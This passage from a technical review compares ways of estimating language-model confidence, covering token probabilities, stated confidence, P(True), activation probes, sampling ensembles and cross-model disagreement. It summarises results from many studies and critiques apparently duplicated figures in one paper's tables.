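| Log-probability of the top token | 0.528 | 0.659 |

The middle column is an AUROC. The last column is the chance that, of two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often also has the higher average confidence. Part of the gap comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, and without them the difference for self-certainty was no longer statistically clear. Even so, these scores look better suited to flagging risky requests than to picking the best of several drafts.

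In all five models, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher average certainty than words. The later pieces of a long word also had higher certainty than the first piece, because the rest of a word is usually easy to predict from its start. A response full of tables or lists could therefore score higher than equally good prose, which is a particular concern for instruction-following because prompts often dictate the format.

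The position of the tokens matters too. In the same experiments, the first 1,000 tokens were enough to rank questions by difficulty but hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The tokens of the final answer separated them best for four of the five models. Many open-ended responses, such as blog posts, have no distinct final answer.

### Asking the model, or reading its activations

Stated confidence is the simplest measure to collect. Heo and colleagues asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how likely the response was to follow the instructions. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) also describes asking for two candidate answers with a probability for each, or for probabilities over a list of candidates that add up to 1. It warns that a single number may reflect only the answer the model already prefers, whereas a full list makes the model divide the probability between that answer and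 the alternatives. Open-ended requests, such as for an essay, have no short list of alternatives, so usually only the single number is available.

Small models may be unable to score their own responses. The 7B models that Huang and colleagues tested mostly failed to produce a score from 1 to 10. Even when a model gives a score, the score may not measure the intended quality. When Heo and colleagues asked LLaMA2-chat-7B to score responses only on compliance with the instruction, it gave well-written responses that broke the instruction a higher average score (7.4) than weak responses that obeyed it (7.0).

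P(True) uses a probability instead of a written number. The developer shows the model its response and asks whether it is correct. Heo and colleagues offered two options, A for a response that follows the instructions and B for one that does not. The normalised score is

$$c = \frac{p(A)}{p(A) + p(B)}$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, the raw score is 0.60 and the normalised score is 0.80.

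A linear probe skips the question and works from the network's activations. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the list of numbers that one layer produces while the model processes the response. The probe computes

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

and training chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ so that $c$ is close to 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. Heo and colleagues found that probes did better than token probabilities or the model's own verdict, though they too struggled with subtle violations. The labels are the main cost, and a developer may have to collect them again for each new task. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, cite evidence that classifiers trained on internal states and other uncertainty measures can struggle on new datasets.

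### Confidence that changes with the wording

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (January 2026) measured how much confidence shifts with the prompt's wording in nine models, from OLMo 2 7B to GPT-4o, on four sets of short factual questions. The researchers tested stated confidence with seven ways of asking for the number, and the other measures with ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question as short as possible". Three of the measures need no labels, and two learn from labelled answers: Platt scaling, which adjusts a probability score with two fitted constants, and a trained classifier, which is a separate small language model.

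| Measure | Standard deviation across wordings | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.084 | 0.729 | 0.280 |
| Stated confidence | 0.096 | 0.629 | 0.384 |
| P(True) | 0.061 | 0.774 | 0.256 |
| Platt scaling | 0.016 | 0.766 | 0.162 |
| Trained classifier | 0.013 | 0.754 | 0.117 |

These averages hide very large differences on individual questions. On a question about a children's television series, GPT-4o's stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on how the researchers asked. Mistral's 123B model named the wrong winner of a dancing contest and stated an average confidence of 0.96, while P(True) averaged 0.07 for the same question.

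Stated confidence was the least stable measure partly because its prompts varied more than those for the other measures. Its seven prompts included different numerical scales and a list of phrases such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted to numbers. When they varied only the instruction to answer, as they had for the other measures, its standard deviation fell to 0.032, lower than that of P(True). A developer can avoid much of this instability by always using the same wording for the confidence question.

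Stability can also be a sign that a score doesn't depend on the answer. The researchers measured how much more a confidence score differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Platt scaling, stated confidence and the trained classifier all did worse on this test than random numbers, while P(True) did best. In a simulation, a score based only on each question's difficulty, and not on the answer, still did well on both standard measures, with an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01.

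### Choosing between the answers of different models

Comparing answers from different models is even harder, because a confidence of 0.9 may mean different things in different models. In November 2026, Smith and Ferrie tested 34 scores on models that take both images and text. Each model answered each question and scored its own answer, and the software chose the answer with the highest score. They tested 20 combinations of models and 4 sets of 3 runs from a single model, on 20 datasets with normal and shortened prompts.

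With the right score for each case, the chosen answers usually beat those of the best single model. But even the leading scores came within half a point of the best result in only about 30% of experiments. The table gives results for a version of P(True) that searches the reply for the word "true" or "false". MathVista consists of maths questions about images. WildVision has open-ended questions, and its figure is the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer.

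| Models | MathVista: best single model | MathVista: chosen by P(True) | WildVision: best single model | WildVision: chosen by P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 70.2 | 70.9 | 44.6 | 41.1 |
| GLM-4.6V and Qwen3.5-9B | 81.8 | 76.1 | 57.5 | 46.3 |
| GLM-4.6V and Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning | 81.7 | 83.8 | 55.5 | 53.1 |
| Three runs of Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning | 81.7 | 84.1 | 54.9 | 57.7 |

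On the open-ended questions, all three mixtures did worse than their best model alone. Three runs of one model did better, but the gain of 2.8 points is not much larger than the variation between repeats of the experiment. The single-model result is more relevant to self-evaluation because runs of the same model at least share a scale.

A formatting quirk made a simpler version of P(True) seem the best overall. This version used the probability of "true" as the first token of the reply, but GLM-4.6V almost always begins with a formatting marker. On one question that GLM got wrong, this version gave a confidence of 2.6%, while the search version found "true" later in the reply with a probability of 98.9%. The software therefore rejected GLM's answers whether they were right or wrong, which raised accuracy because the models paired with it were often better. Asking models to answer briefly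 also changed which scores did well. Normalising P(True) generally made the results worse.

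## Ensemble scores compared with single-response scores

When questions have one right answer, ensemble scores perform better in some studies and single-response scores perform better in others. The result often depends on which single-response score the researchers chose. For open-ended requests, the most direct comparison is by Huang and colleagues, but part of its results table is unreliable.

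### Questions with one right answer

Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. The questions were yes-or-no (BoolQ), about a passage (SQuAD), general knowledge (TriviaQA) and school maths (GSM8K). They compared sequence probability with the average similarity among five sampled answers, and with CoCoA, the hybrid of probability and agreement from *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, which used ten sampled answers. The AUROCs were:

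| Dataset | Sequence probability | Agreement among five answers | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.673 | – | 0.687 |
| SQuAD | 0.836 | 0.758 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.793 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.838 | – | 0.786 |

Sequence probability beat agreement on both datasets where the table gives both, with a fraction of the computation. By a rough calculation, each lead is a little under two standard errors. However, the two scores were not computed on the same answers. On TriviaQA, 61% of the answers with a sequence probability were correct, compared with 51% of those with an agreement score. The agreement score was also an average over every pair of answers, instead of a comparison of each sample with the answer under test.

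The CoCoA column gives a fairer comparison, because accuracy was nearly the same as for sequence probability. CoCoA's ten extra answers raised AUROC by at most 0.014, and on GSM8K they lowered it by 0.052. ECE fell on three of the four datasets, most sharply on SQuAD, from 0.122 to 0.062. However, the researchers rescaled both scores using the range of values in the test set, so the ECE figures may not hold for new questions.

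*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found the opposite ranking with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. On GSM8K, the harder MATH problems and Natural Questions, agreement had a higher AUROC and a lower ECE than stated confidence or perplexity (which was available only for Llama). The two studies used different models and different single-response scores, and the result for perplexity is little evidence that agreement would also outperform sequence probability.

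Stated confidence is another cheap rival, and it can also benefit from repetition. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured both on three open-weight models that reason before answering. On psychology questions, the average AUROCs were:

| Responses | Stated confidence | Agreement | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.681 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.755 |
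| 5 | 0.729 | 0.700 | 0.777 |
| 8 | 0.737 | 0.725 | 0.786 |

One stated confidence did better than agreement between two responses, and agreement among eight had an AUROC only 0.044 higher than stated confidence. Combining stated confidence and agreement from two responses beat either signal alone from eight. On law questions, one stated confidence ranked last of the three, with an AUROC of 0.584 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.618 for agreement between two responses and 0.666 for agreement among eight.

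*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking a model for its confidence repeatedly gave a steadier signal than asking once. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence was better for choosing which questions to answer. With so few questions, the uncertainty intervals were too wide to rank the three measures.

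In a larger, preregistered study, *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on medical questions. They sampled ten answers per question and used the entropy of those answers to predict errors. The AUROC was 0.73 on questions about long patient records (LongHealth), 0.69 on biomedical questions (BioASQ), 0.58 on questions about research papers (PubMedQA) and 0.56 on predicting where emergency patients would go next (MIMIC-IV-ED). Each 95% interval extended no more than 0.04 on either side.

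The difference comes from how much the wrong answers varied. On LongHealth, average agreement was 0.94 for correct answers and 0.77 for wrong ones. On the emergency data, it was 0.83 and 0.79, so agreement did little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The headline results include no single-response score, so they don't show whether one response would have done as well as ten samples.

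Developers with labelled answers may do better by training a classifier. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven existing methods on five models that take images and text. The methods included prompt ensembles, but the two strongest were classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. Nearly all the test questions had short answers, and only 60 of about 30,500 came from an open-ended dataset.

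### Constraints and code

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to instruction-following. They sampled five responses per prompt from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, took the majority answer and used entropy to predict whether that answer was wrong. Across all tasks, the majority answer was wrong 9.5% of the time when the five responses agreed and 61.6% of the time when they did not.

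The AUROC was 0.680 on school maths, 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.963 on 30 prompts with constraints, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits. For the constraint prompts, a program first marked each response as passing or failing, and the entropy measured how much those marks varied. The high AUROC therefore doesn't show that comparing the sentences themselves works well. The entropy of five responses is 0.67 if three pass and zero if all five pass, however different the sentences are.

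A developer who has a program that checks whether responses comply with the instructions doesn't need a confidence score. Without that program, the software would have to compare the sentences themselves, and five good sentences about the weather would probably all be different. The study also had no baseline that used token probabilities, so it cannot show whether sampling was worth the extra computation.

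Code is a useful middle case because correct programs can look quite different, yet tests can check them. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, gave three small code models several system prompts with the same meaning and sampled one program per prompt. They computed the mean token entropy of each program, then took the mean and variance of these figures across the prompts. A logistic regression, fitted on problems with known results, turned the two numbers into a predicted chance of failure. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the correlations with passing the tests were as follows (more negative is better):

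| Score | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy, one program | −0.416 | −0.234 | −0.216 |
| Entropy across prompts, fitted | −0.631 | −0.476 | 0.021 |
| Semantic entropy probe, one program | −0.196 | −0.475 | −0.416 |

The prompt ensemble clearly outperformed single-program entropy for two models, but its score had no relationship with correctness for the third. Some of the gain may come from fitting the ensemble to labelled results, which single-program entropy did not use. The last row shows a classifier trained to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations for one program. It matched the ensemble on Qwen and did much better on DeepSeek, but it was the weakest of the three methods on Llama.

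The strongest score in the study, with correlations of up to 0.842, is called P(True) but does not involve asking the model anything. Rakasi and colleagues ran the tests on several sampled programs and took the share that passed. As with the constraint checker, the result is evidence about an outside check, not self-evaluation.

### Open requests graded by GPT-4

Huang and colleagues compared ensemble scores with single-response scores on MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, using LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, two small models from 2023. For each score, they mainly report the Pearson correlation with GPT-4's grades, averaged over the two benchmarks.

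In the first version of the paper, the only ensemble came from dropout:

| Score | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-Var (variance within the response) | 0.606 | 0.539 |
| Softmax-Ent (mean token entropy) | 0.420 | 0.554 |
| Softmax-Var and Softmax-Ent combined | 0.604 | 0.611 |
| Dropout ensemble, mean | 0.268 | 0.063 |
| Dropout ensemble, variance | 0.151 | 0.169 |
| Asking the model for a grade | 0.145 | 0.181 |

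Both single-response scores did much better than both dropout scores on each model. For Vicuna-7B on MT-Bench, the dropout mean had a correlation of only 0.002.

A second version tested a decoding-based and a prompt-based ensemble, each with ten runs. For LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the average correlations were:

| Score | Runs | Correlation with GPT-4's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-Var | 1 | 0.606 |
| Decoding-based ensemble, mean | 10 | 0.486 |
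| Prompt-based ensemble, mean | 10 | 0.481 |
| Sequence probability | 1 | 0.350 |
| Decoding-based ensemble, variance | 10 | 0.302 |
| Prompt-based ensemble, variance | 10 | 0.151 |

Softmax-Var gave a better score from one response than the ensemble means did from ten, but this comparison changes both the number of responses and the quantity measured, since the ensembles average sequence probabilities. Averaging sequence probability over ten runs raised the correlation from 0.350 for a single response to about 0.48. Repetition therefore seems to have improved that score, though not enough to overtake Softmax-Var. The code study had a similar pattern on two of its three models when it averaged entropy across prompts.

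These results do not include Softmax-Var averaged over ten runs, which would be the natural next step. They also do not show that single-response scores are better in general. LLaMA2's Softmax-Ent, at 0.420, was below both ensemble means. Softmax-Var was the best single-response score for LLaMA2 but not for Vicuna-7B, so a developer could not have known in advance which score to choose.

Huang and colleagues also pointed out that their scores could beat outside judges. For LLaMA2's responses, scores from GPT-3.5 had an average correlation of 0.552 with GPT-4's grades, and scores from Auto-J, a model trained for grading, had 0.513. Both judges are now weak baselines. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports correlations of up to 0.87 on MT-Bench and 0.60 on Vicuna-Bench for newer judges, although on different responses.

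### Two explanations for the weak ensembles

The first version's main explanation is that repeated runs measure confidence about the request and not about one response. That distinction is real, but it explains less here than it might seem to. Each model gave one graded response per question, so the correlation compares responses to different requests. A score that measured only the difficulty of each request could still correlate well with the grades, because harder requests tend to get worse responses.

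Another experiment in the same version also weakens this explanation. The researchers computed their single-response scores with and without the tokens of the user's instruction. The Pearson correlations on MT-Bench were:

| Score | Response only | Instruction and response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, Softmax-Ent | 0.413 | 0.467 |
| LLaMA2, Softmax-Var | 0.584 | 0.561 |
| Vicuna, Softmax-Ent | 0.423 | 0.469 |
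| Vicuna, Softmax-Var | 0.393 | 0.463 |

Including the instruction helped in three of the four cases, and Huang and colleagues concluded that confidence about the instruction is itself a useful sign of quality. Their main results use the right-hand figures, so the scores that beat the ensembles also measured confidence about the instruction. Measuring it therefore cannot explain why the ensembles did worse. Huang and colleagues also suggested a mismatch with training, which better explains the dropout results but does not apply to sampling or to new prompts.

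The second version offers a different explanation, which is that ten passes are too few. The published correlations allow a rough test. Suppose each run's score is a stable part, which predicts the grade, plus random noise. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two runs, and $r_\infty$ is the correlation with the grades after unlimited runs, then the correlation after $N$ runs is

$$r_N = r_\infty\sqrt{\frac{N\rho}{1 + (N-1)\rho}}$$

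Taking 0.350 for one run and 0.486 for ten gives $\rho \approx 0.47$ and $r_\infty \approx 0.51$. Twenty runs would give about 0.50, and even unlimited runs would leave the decoding-based ensemble well below 0.606. The estimate is crude because it uses two uncertain correlations and treats the graded response like any other run. But it is consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues, which levelled off after about five altered prompts, and those of Fomicheva and colleagues, which improved very little beyond ten runs.

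Having too few runs is a better explanation for a weak variance score, because with ten runs and normally distributed scores, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 47% of the true value. The variance rows also have the most serious problems.

### Checking the figures

In the second version, the row for the variance of LLaMA2's prompt-based ensemble repeats the first version's dropout variance row, with all six correlations (three per benchmark) identical to four decimal places. Several other variance figures differ from the dropout figures only in the first digit. Two different experiments would not produce such matches by chance, so at least some of these figures cannot be results for the method listed beside them. The tables do not show how this happened or what the correct values are. The 0.302 and 0.151 above therefore deserve no weight, and neither does any conclusion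 that variance across runs is worse than the mean.

Some of the ensemble means look odd too. On MT-Bench, Kendall's coefficient is higher than Spearman's in three of these rows, though it is normally lower. For two normally distributed quantities with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, Kendall's would be about 0.33 and Spearman's about 0.48. Softmax-Var follows this pattern for LLaMA2 on MT-Bench, with a Kendall's coefficient of 0.470 and a Spearman's of 0.624. Tied grades can narrow the gap but would seldom reverse it. The reversal also occurs twice in the first version, among the results for asking the model for a grade. It doesn't prove that the figures are wrong, but it is a good reason to recompute the ensemble means before relying on them.

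In the abstract of their November 2024 conference paper, Huang and colleagues call the softmax distribution a reliable indicator of quality and do not mention ensembles, so they did not present the ensemble comparison as a main result.

Even if every figure were right, the correlations would be quite uncertain, because each benchmark has only 80 questions. A correlation of 0.41 has a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.58. The correlation of 0.561 for LLaMA2's Softmax-Var on MT-Bench has an interval of 0.39 to 0.70, so the two intervals overlap substantially.

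Overlap alone doesn't show whether the two scores differ significantly, because both are computed on the same questions and an unusual set of questions would affect both. Significance depends on how strongly the two scores correlate. Treating the benchmarks as separate samples, the gap between 0.606 and 0.486 would fall just short of the usual 5% significance level if the correlation were 0.5, and would pass it at 0.7. The gap of 0.005 between the decoding-based and prompt-based means is far too small to favour either.

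The averages also cover very different requests, so Softmax-Var could correlate with GPT-4's grades on maths but not on writing without much effect on the overall figure. Each MT-Bench category has only ten questions, so a correlation of 0.5 within one category has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.19 to 0.86.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared professional short fiction with continuations written by language models. Higher uncertainty was consistently associated with higher quality, with diminishing returns at the extremes. A score that treats low uncertainty as a good sign would therefore tend to rank the weaker story higher. The same concern applies to agreement, since a model that produces the same predictable plot ten times would get a high score.

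### Compliance that a program can check

Heo and colleagues tested six single-response measures on IFEval, using greedy-decoded responses from LLaMA2-chat 7B and 13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini. Most measures performed close to chance. The 24 AUROCs ranged from 0.43, for perplexity, to 0.61, for the 13B model's sequence probability.

IFEval makes it hard to tell why, because a response's length, its general quality and the severity of its mistakes all vary along with compliance. Heo and colleagues therefore built two more sets of responses. For the Controlled set, GPT-4 wrote correct, clearly wrong and slightly wrong responses of similar length. In one example, the task is to write a short résumé for a refinery operator, including the words "friends" and "Hanson". The clearly wrong response has neither word, and the slightly wrong one has only "Hanson". The Realistic set uses five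 models' own responses at their natural lengths. Both sets include only responses that GPT-4 rated above 8 out of 9 for general quality.

They also added a linear probe, trained on 70% of the data and tested on the rest. These are the AUROCs averaged over the four models:

| Measure | IFEval | Controlled, clear errors | Controlled, slight errors | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
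| Normalised P(True) | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| P(True) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Perplexity | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Sequence probability | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Linear probe | – | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

When responses were roughly equal in length and errors were easy to see, asking the model worked moderately well, and the probe worked better. When the errors were slight, no method averaged above 0.56. Perplexity scored below chance on IFEval and 0.60 on clear errors, while sequence probability did well only on the Realistic set, where wrong responses tended to be longer.

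The best measure also varied between models. On clear errors, Mistral's stated confidence scored 0.71 and its normalised P(True) 0.66, while Phi-3-mini's scored 0.64 and 0.72. LLaMA2 13B was no better than the best of the smaller models at judging responses by either method.

Only the IFEval column measures self-evaluation in the strict sense. In the other columns, all four models scored the same responses, most or all of which came from another model. The probabilities a model gives to GPT-4's text partly reflect how closely GPT-4's style resembles its own. The constructed sets still show which errors a model can recognise, but a developer should not expect the same figures when a model scores its own responses.

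These results look much worse than the correlations on MT-Bench, but IFEval measures only whether a response follows instructions. For LLaMA2-7B, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.44 on IFEval and a correlation of 0.47 with GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench. Heo and colleagues did not test Softmax-Var, so we don't know how well it predicts compliance.

They did not test ensembles either, arguing that methods based on differences in meaning are better suited to factual questions than to strict compliance. The single-response results were weak enough that an ensemble could improve on them without performing well, but they don't show that it would.

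### The missing comparison with current models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare ensembles with single-response scores on open instructions using current models. The constraint prompts in *When Models Hesitate* are the closest match, but they depend on a checker and have no single-response baseline. *Self-Judge* (2024) correlated perplexity and a sampling-based measure called VRO with GPT-4's scores for instruction-following, but only as baselines for the judge models it trained.

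Researchers could run this comparison on models with downloadable weights, which still provide the token probabilities that most single-response scores need. IFEval++ would be a good first benchmark because it already includes reworded prompts and has plenty of failures to predict. For the models with downloadable weights that Dong and colleagues tested, success rates were 23% to 62% lower when a model had to pass all ten related prompts than when it had to pass only the original.

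## When agreement misleads

Agreement can mislead because a model may return the same wrong answer on every run, which makes the answer look reliable. It may also return a different good answer each time, which makes all of them look doubtful.

### Errors that repeat on every run

Resampling can't reveal errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has a 99% probability of giving a particular wrong answer, there is more than a one-in-three chance that a hundred runs will all return it.

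Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They generated one greedy answer and 15 random samples per question, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 responses had the same meaning. On science and trivia questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models made far fewer errors that varied between runs than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

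Some of these errors may be less stable than the name suggests, because the samples were drawn at temperature 0.5. If a model splits its probability 80 to 20 between two one-token answers, all 15 samples will return the likelier one only 4% of the time at temperature 1, but 40% of the time at temperature 0.5.

Tan and colleagues then measured how well several scores separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs averaged over four models and two datasets:

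| Score | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a classifier on a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy went from the best score that needs no labels to slightly worse than guessing. This is largely because the researchers selected errors with perfect agreement, which can't have lower agreement than correct answers. The results for the other scores are more informative because the researchers didn't use those scores to select the errors. Token probability and P(True) also got much worse, so single-response measures don't solve the problem, although P(True) remained somewhat useful.

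### Rewording exposes only some of them

Rewording can expose an error that depends on how the user asked, but not a false belief that the model returns under every wording.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and both a language model and an NLI classifier checked that the meaning had not changed. The models used deterministic decoding, so any change in an answer should come from the wording. The researchers graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The results for GPT-4.1 were:

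| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority across wordings | Questions where the grade varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, rewording hardly affected overall accuracy, but it changed the grade on almost 30% of questions. The other 70% got the same grade under every wording. At most 38% of all questions can have been correct under every wording, so at least 32% were either answered wrongly every time or never attempted. The wrong answers may still have differed from one another, in which case an ensemble would have detected some of the disagreement.

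Models that failed on the original question often succeeded on at least one paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably, but more guesses also produce more correct answers by chance. They also had the model paraphrase each question before answering. On SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models. However, Qwen3 8B's correct answers rose only from 2.7% to 4.0% while its wrong answers rose from 48% to 76%, because it declined to answer much less often.

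The share of a model's errors that persist when the prompt changes depends on the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 older open-weight models multiple-choice questions and shuffled the answer options or the worked examples in the prompt. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, Pythia-12B was right 20% of the time and changed its choice on only 20% of questions, so it must have chosen the same wrong option every time on at least 60%. On the medical questions in Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat was right 35% of the time and changed its choice on 61%, which looks more like guessing. An ensemble would be much more useful for the medical questions than for the misconceptions.

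Ganesh and colleagues also found that perplexity, entropy and two other detection scores usually distinguished stable answers from unstable ones more clearly than right answers from wrong ones. This is to be expected, because the scores are computed without outside facts. *SAC3* (2023) combines rewording with resampling by comparing the original answer with several responses to each altered question, but this combination does not remove the limit.

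### Tuned models sample narrowly

Training a model to follow instructions can also produce high agreement. Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it chose 42 in 78% of 200 calls (*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, 2026). When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

They then had GPT-4o answer opinion-poll questions as people with a given age, income, party and so on. They repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each at temperature 1, and in 57% of them all 50 answers were the same. Yet when asked in a single call for the range of answers the public would give, GPT-4o came more than twice as close to the real poll results as the simulated people did.

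Raising the temperature has little effect because the gap between the top two logits can be large. For some of the artificial tasks, it was more than 14. At a temperature of 2, the highest that the service allows, a gap of 14 still makes the leading answer about 1,100 times as likely as the runner-up. A 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

The researchers measured how much each change increased the entropy of repeated answers to the poll questions:

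| Change | Increase in entropy |
|---|---|
| Temperature of 1.5 instead of 1 | 0.069 |
| New spacing, punctuation or opening words | 0.003 |
| New question phrasing, option order and position of the person's description | 0.417 |

On five open-ended survey tasks with four open-weight models, paraphrasing the prompt raised entropy by 0.98 on average, compared with 0.01 for superficial changes. A prompt-based ensemble that only adds line breaks or punctuation may therefore produce almost the same response every time. Changing top-p also had little effect.

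Instruction training seems to be a major cause. In three model families, the tuned version matched a requested distribution less closely than the base version. In OLMo 2, the mismatch grew at each stage after pretraining, from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The base models also sampled unreliably, so instruction training seems to have worsened an existing weakness.

Jang and colleagues exclude factual recall from their conclusions, and a simulated person who always gives the same opinion is not making an error. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, provides more direct evidence on factual questions. In the main test, grouping by shared word pairs put all ten responses at temperature 1 into a single group on 40% of TruthfulQA questions, and grouping by embeddings did so on 79%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the 40% only to 38%.

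Questions whose answers all fall into a single group have the same semantic entropy, so its AUROC among them is exactly 0.5. Token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.60 on this 40% of questions, which is better than chance but still weak.

How often responses collapsed into one group varied greatly between models. In a comparison across families, this single-group rate was 28.5% for the tuned Qwen3-14B, 5.5% for LLaMA 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. The base version of Qwen3-14B also had a rate of 1.0%. A developer should therefore measure this rate before relying on a score that depends on varied responses.

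When a model samples narrowly, high agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, because the model might have returned the same text even if the answer were wrong. Disagreement may still be a useful warning on questions with one right answer, but it will occur less often.

### Adding other models

If different models make different mistakes, comparing their answers can expose an error that one model always repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap may be larger between models of equal strength, since the 70B model probably knew more of the answers.

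*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, work led by MIT researchers and published at the ICLR 2026 conference, turns this idea into a score. Let $\bar s_{\text{own}}$ be the average similarity among the target model's own responses, and $\bar s_{\text{all}}$ the average similarity between its responses and those of a group of models that includes it. The method adds two kinds of uncertainty:

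$$\underbrace{(1-\bar s_{\text{own}})}_{\text{disagreement with itself}} + \underbrace{(\bar s_{\text{own}}-\bar s_{\text{all}})}_{\text{extra disagreement with the group}} = 1-\bar s_{\text{all}}$$

The target's agreement with itself cancels out, so the total depends only on how closely its answers match the group's. Suppose the target always names Canberra as the capital of Victoria, and four other models always name Melbourne. If different cities have a similarity of 0, the target's disagreement with itself is 0 but the total is 0.8.

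The researchers used five tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company. According to MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, this simple choice worked better than the more complex ones they tried. They compared ten responses from the target with two from each of the five models, so both methods used ten responses. The AUROCs, averaged over the five models as targets, include:

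| Dataset | Ten responses from one model | Two from each of five models |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| XSUM | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The group improved the score in 42 of 50 combinations of model and dataset. Llama 3.1 8B accounted for five of the eight exceptions. But each dataset had only 100 prompts, and the models answered 91% to 97% of the CoQA and translation prompts correctly, so the large gains there depend on three to nine wrong answers per model.

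Taking more samples from one model helped less than sampling from several models. In a separate test on TriviaQA, going from five to twenty samples raised the average AUROC from 0.74 to 0.77, while a single response from each of the five models gave 0.89. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because with ten responses the gap between the methods is 0.12 in this test but 0.04 in the main results for the same dataset.

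The method also helped on SimpleQA with commercial models, raising the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but at these levels it would still miss many of both models' errors.

The five-model ensemble's running time depends on the hardware. On one GPU, it took 392 seconds, compared with 244 for the single-model ensemble, mostly because the software had to load four more models. On five GPUs in parallel, it took about 78 seconds, but the total GPU time did not fall.

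Comparing a model's answer with other models' answers is arguably no longer self-evaluation, because the other models help judge the answer, even though they never see it. A developer who can run those models could also use one to grade the answer directly or to produce a replacement. The study's baselines include neither option, so they don't show whether comparing answers is the best use of the extra models.

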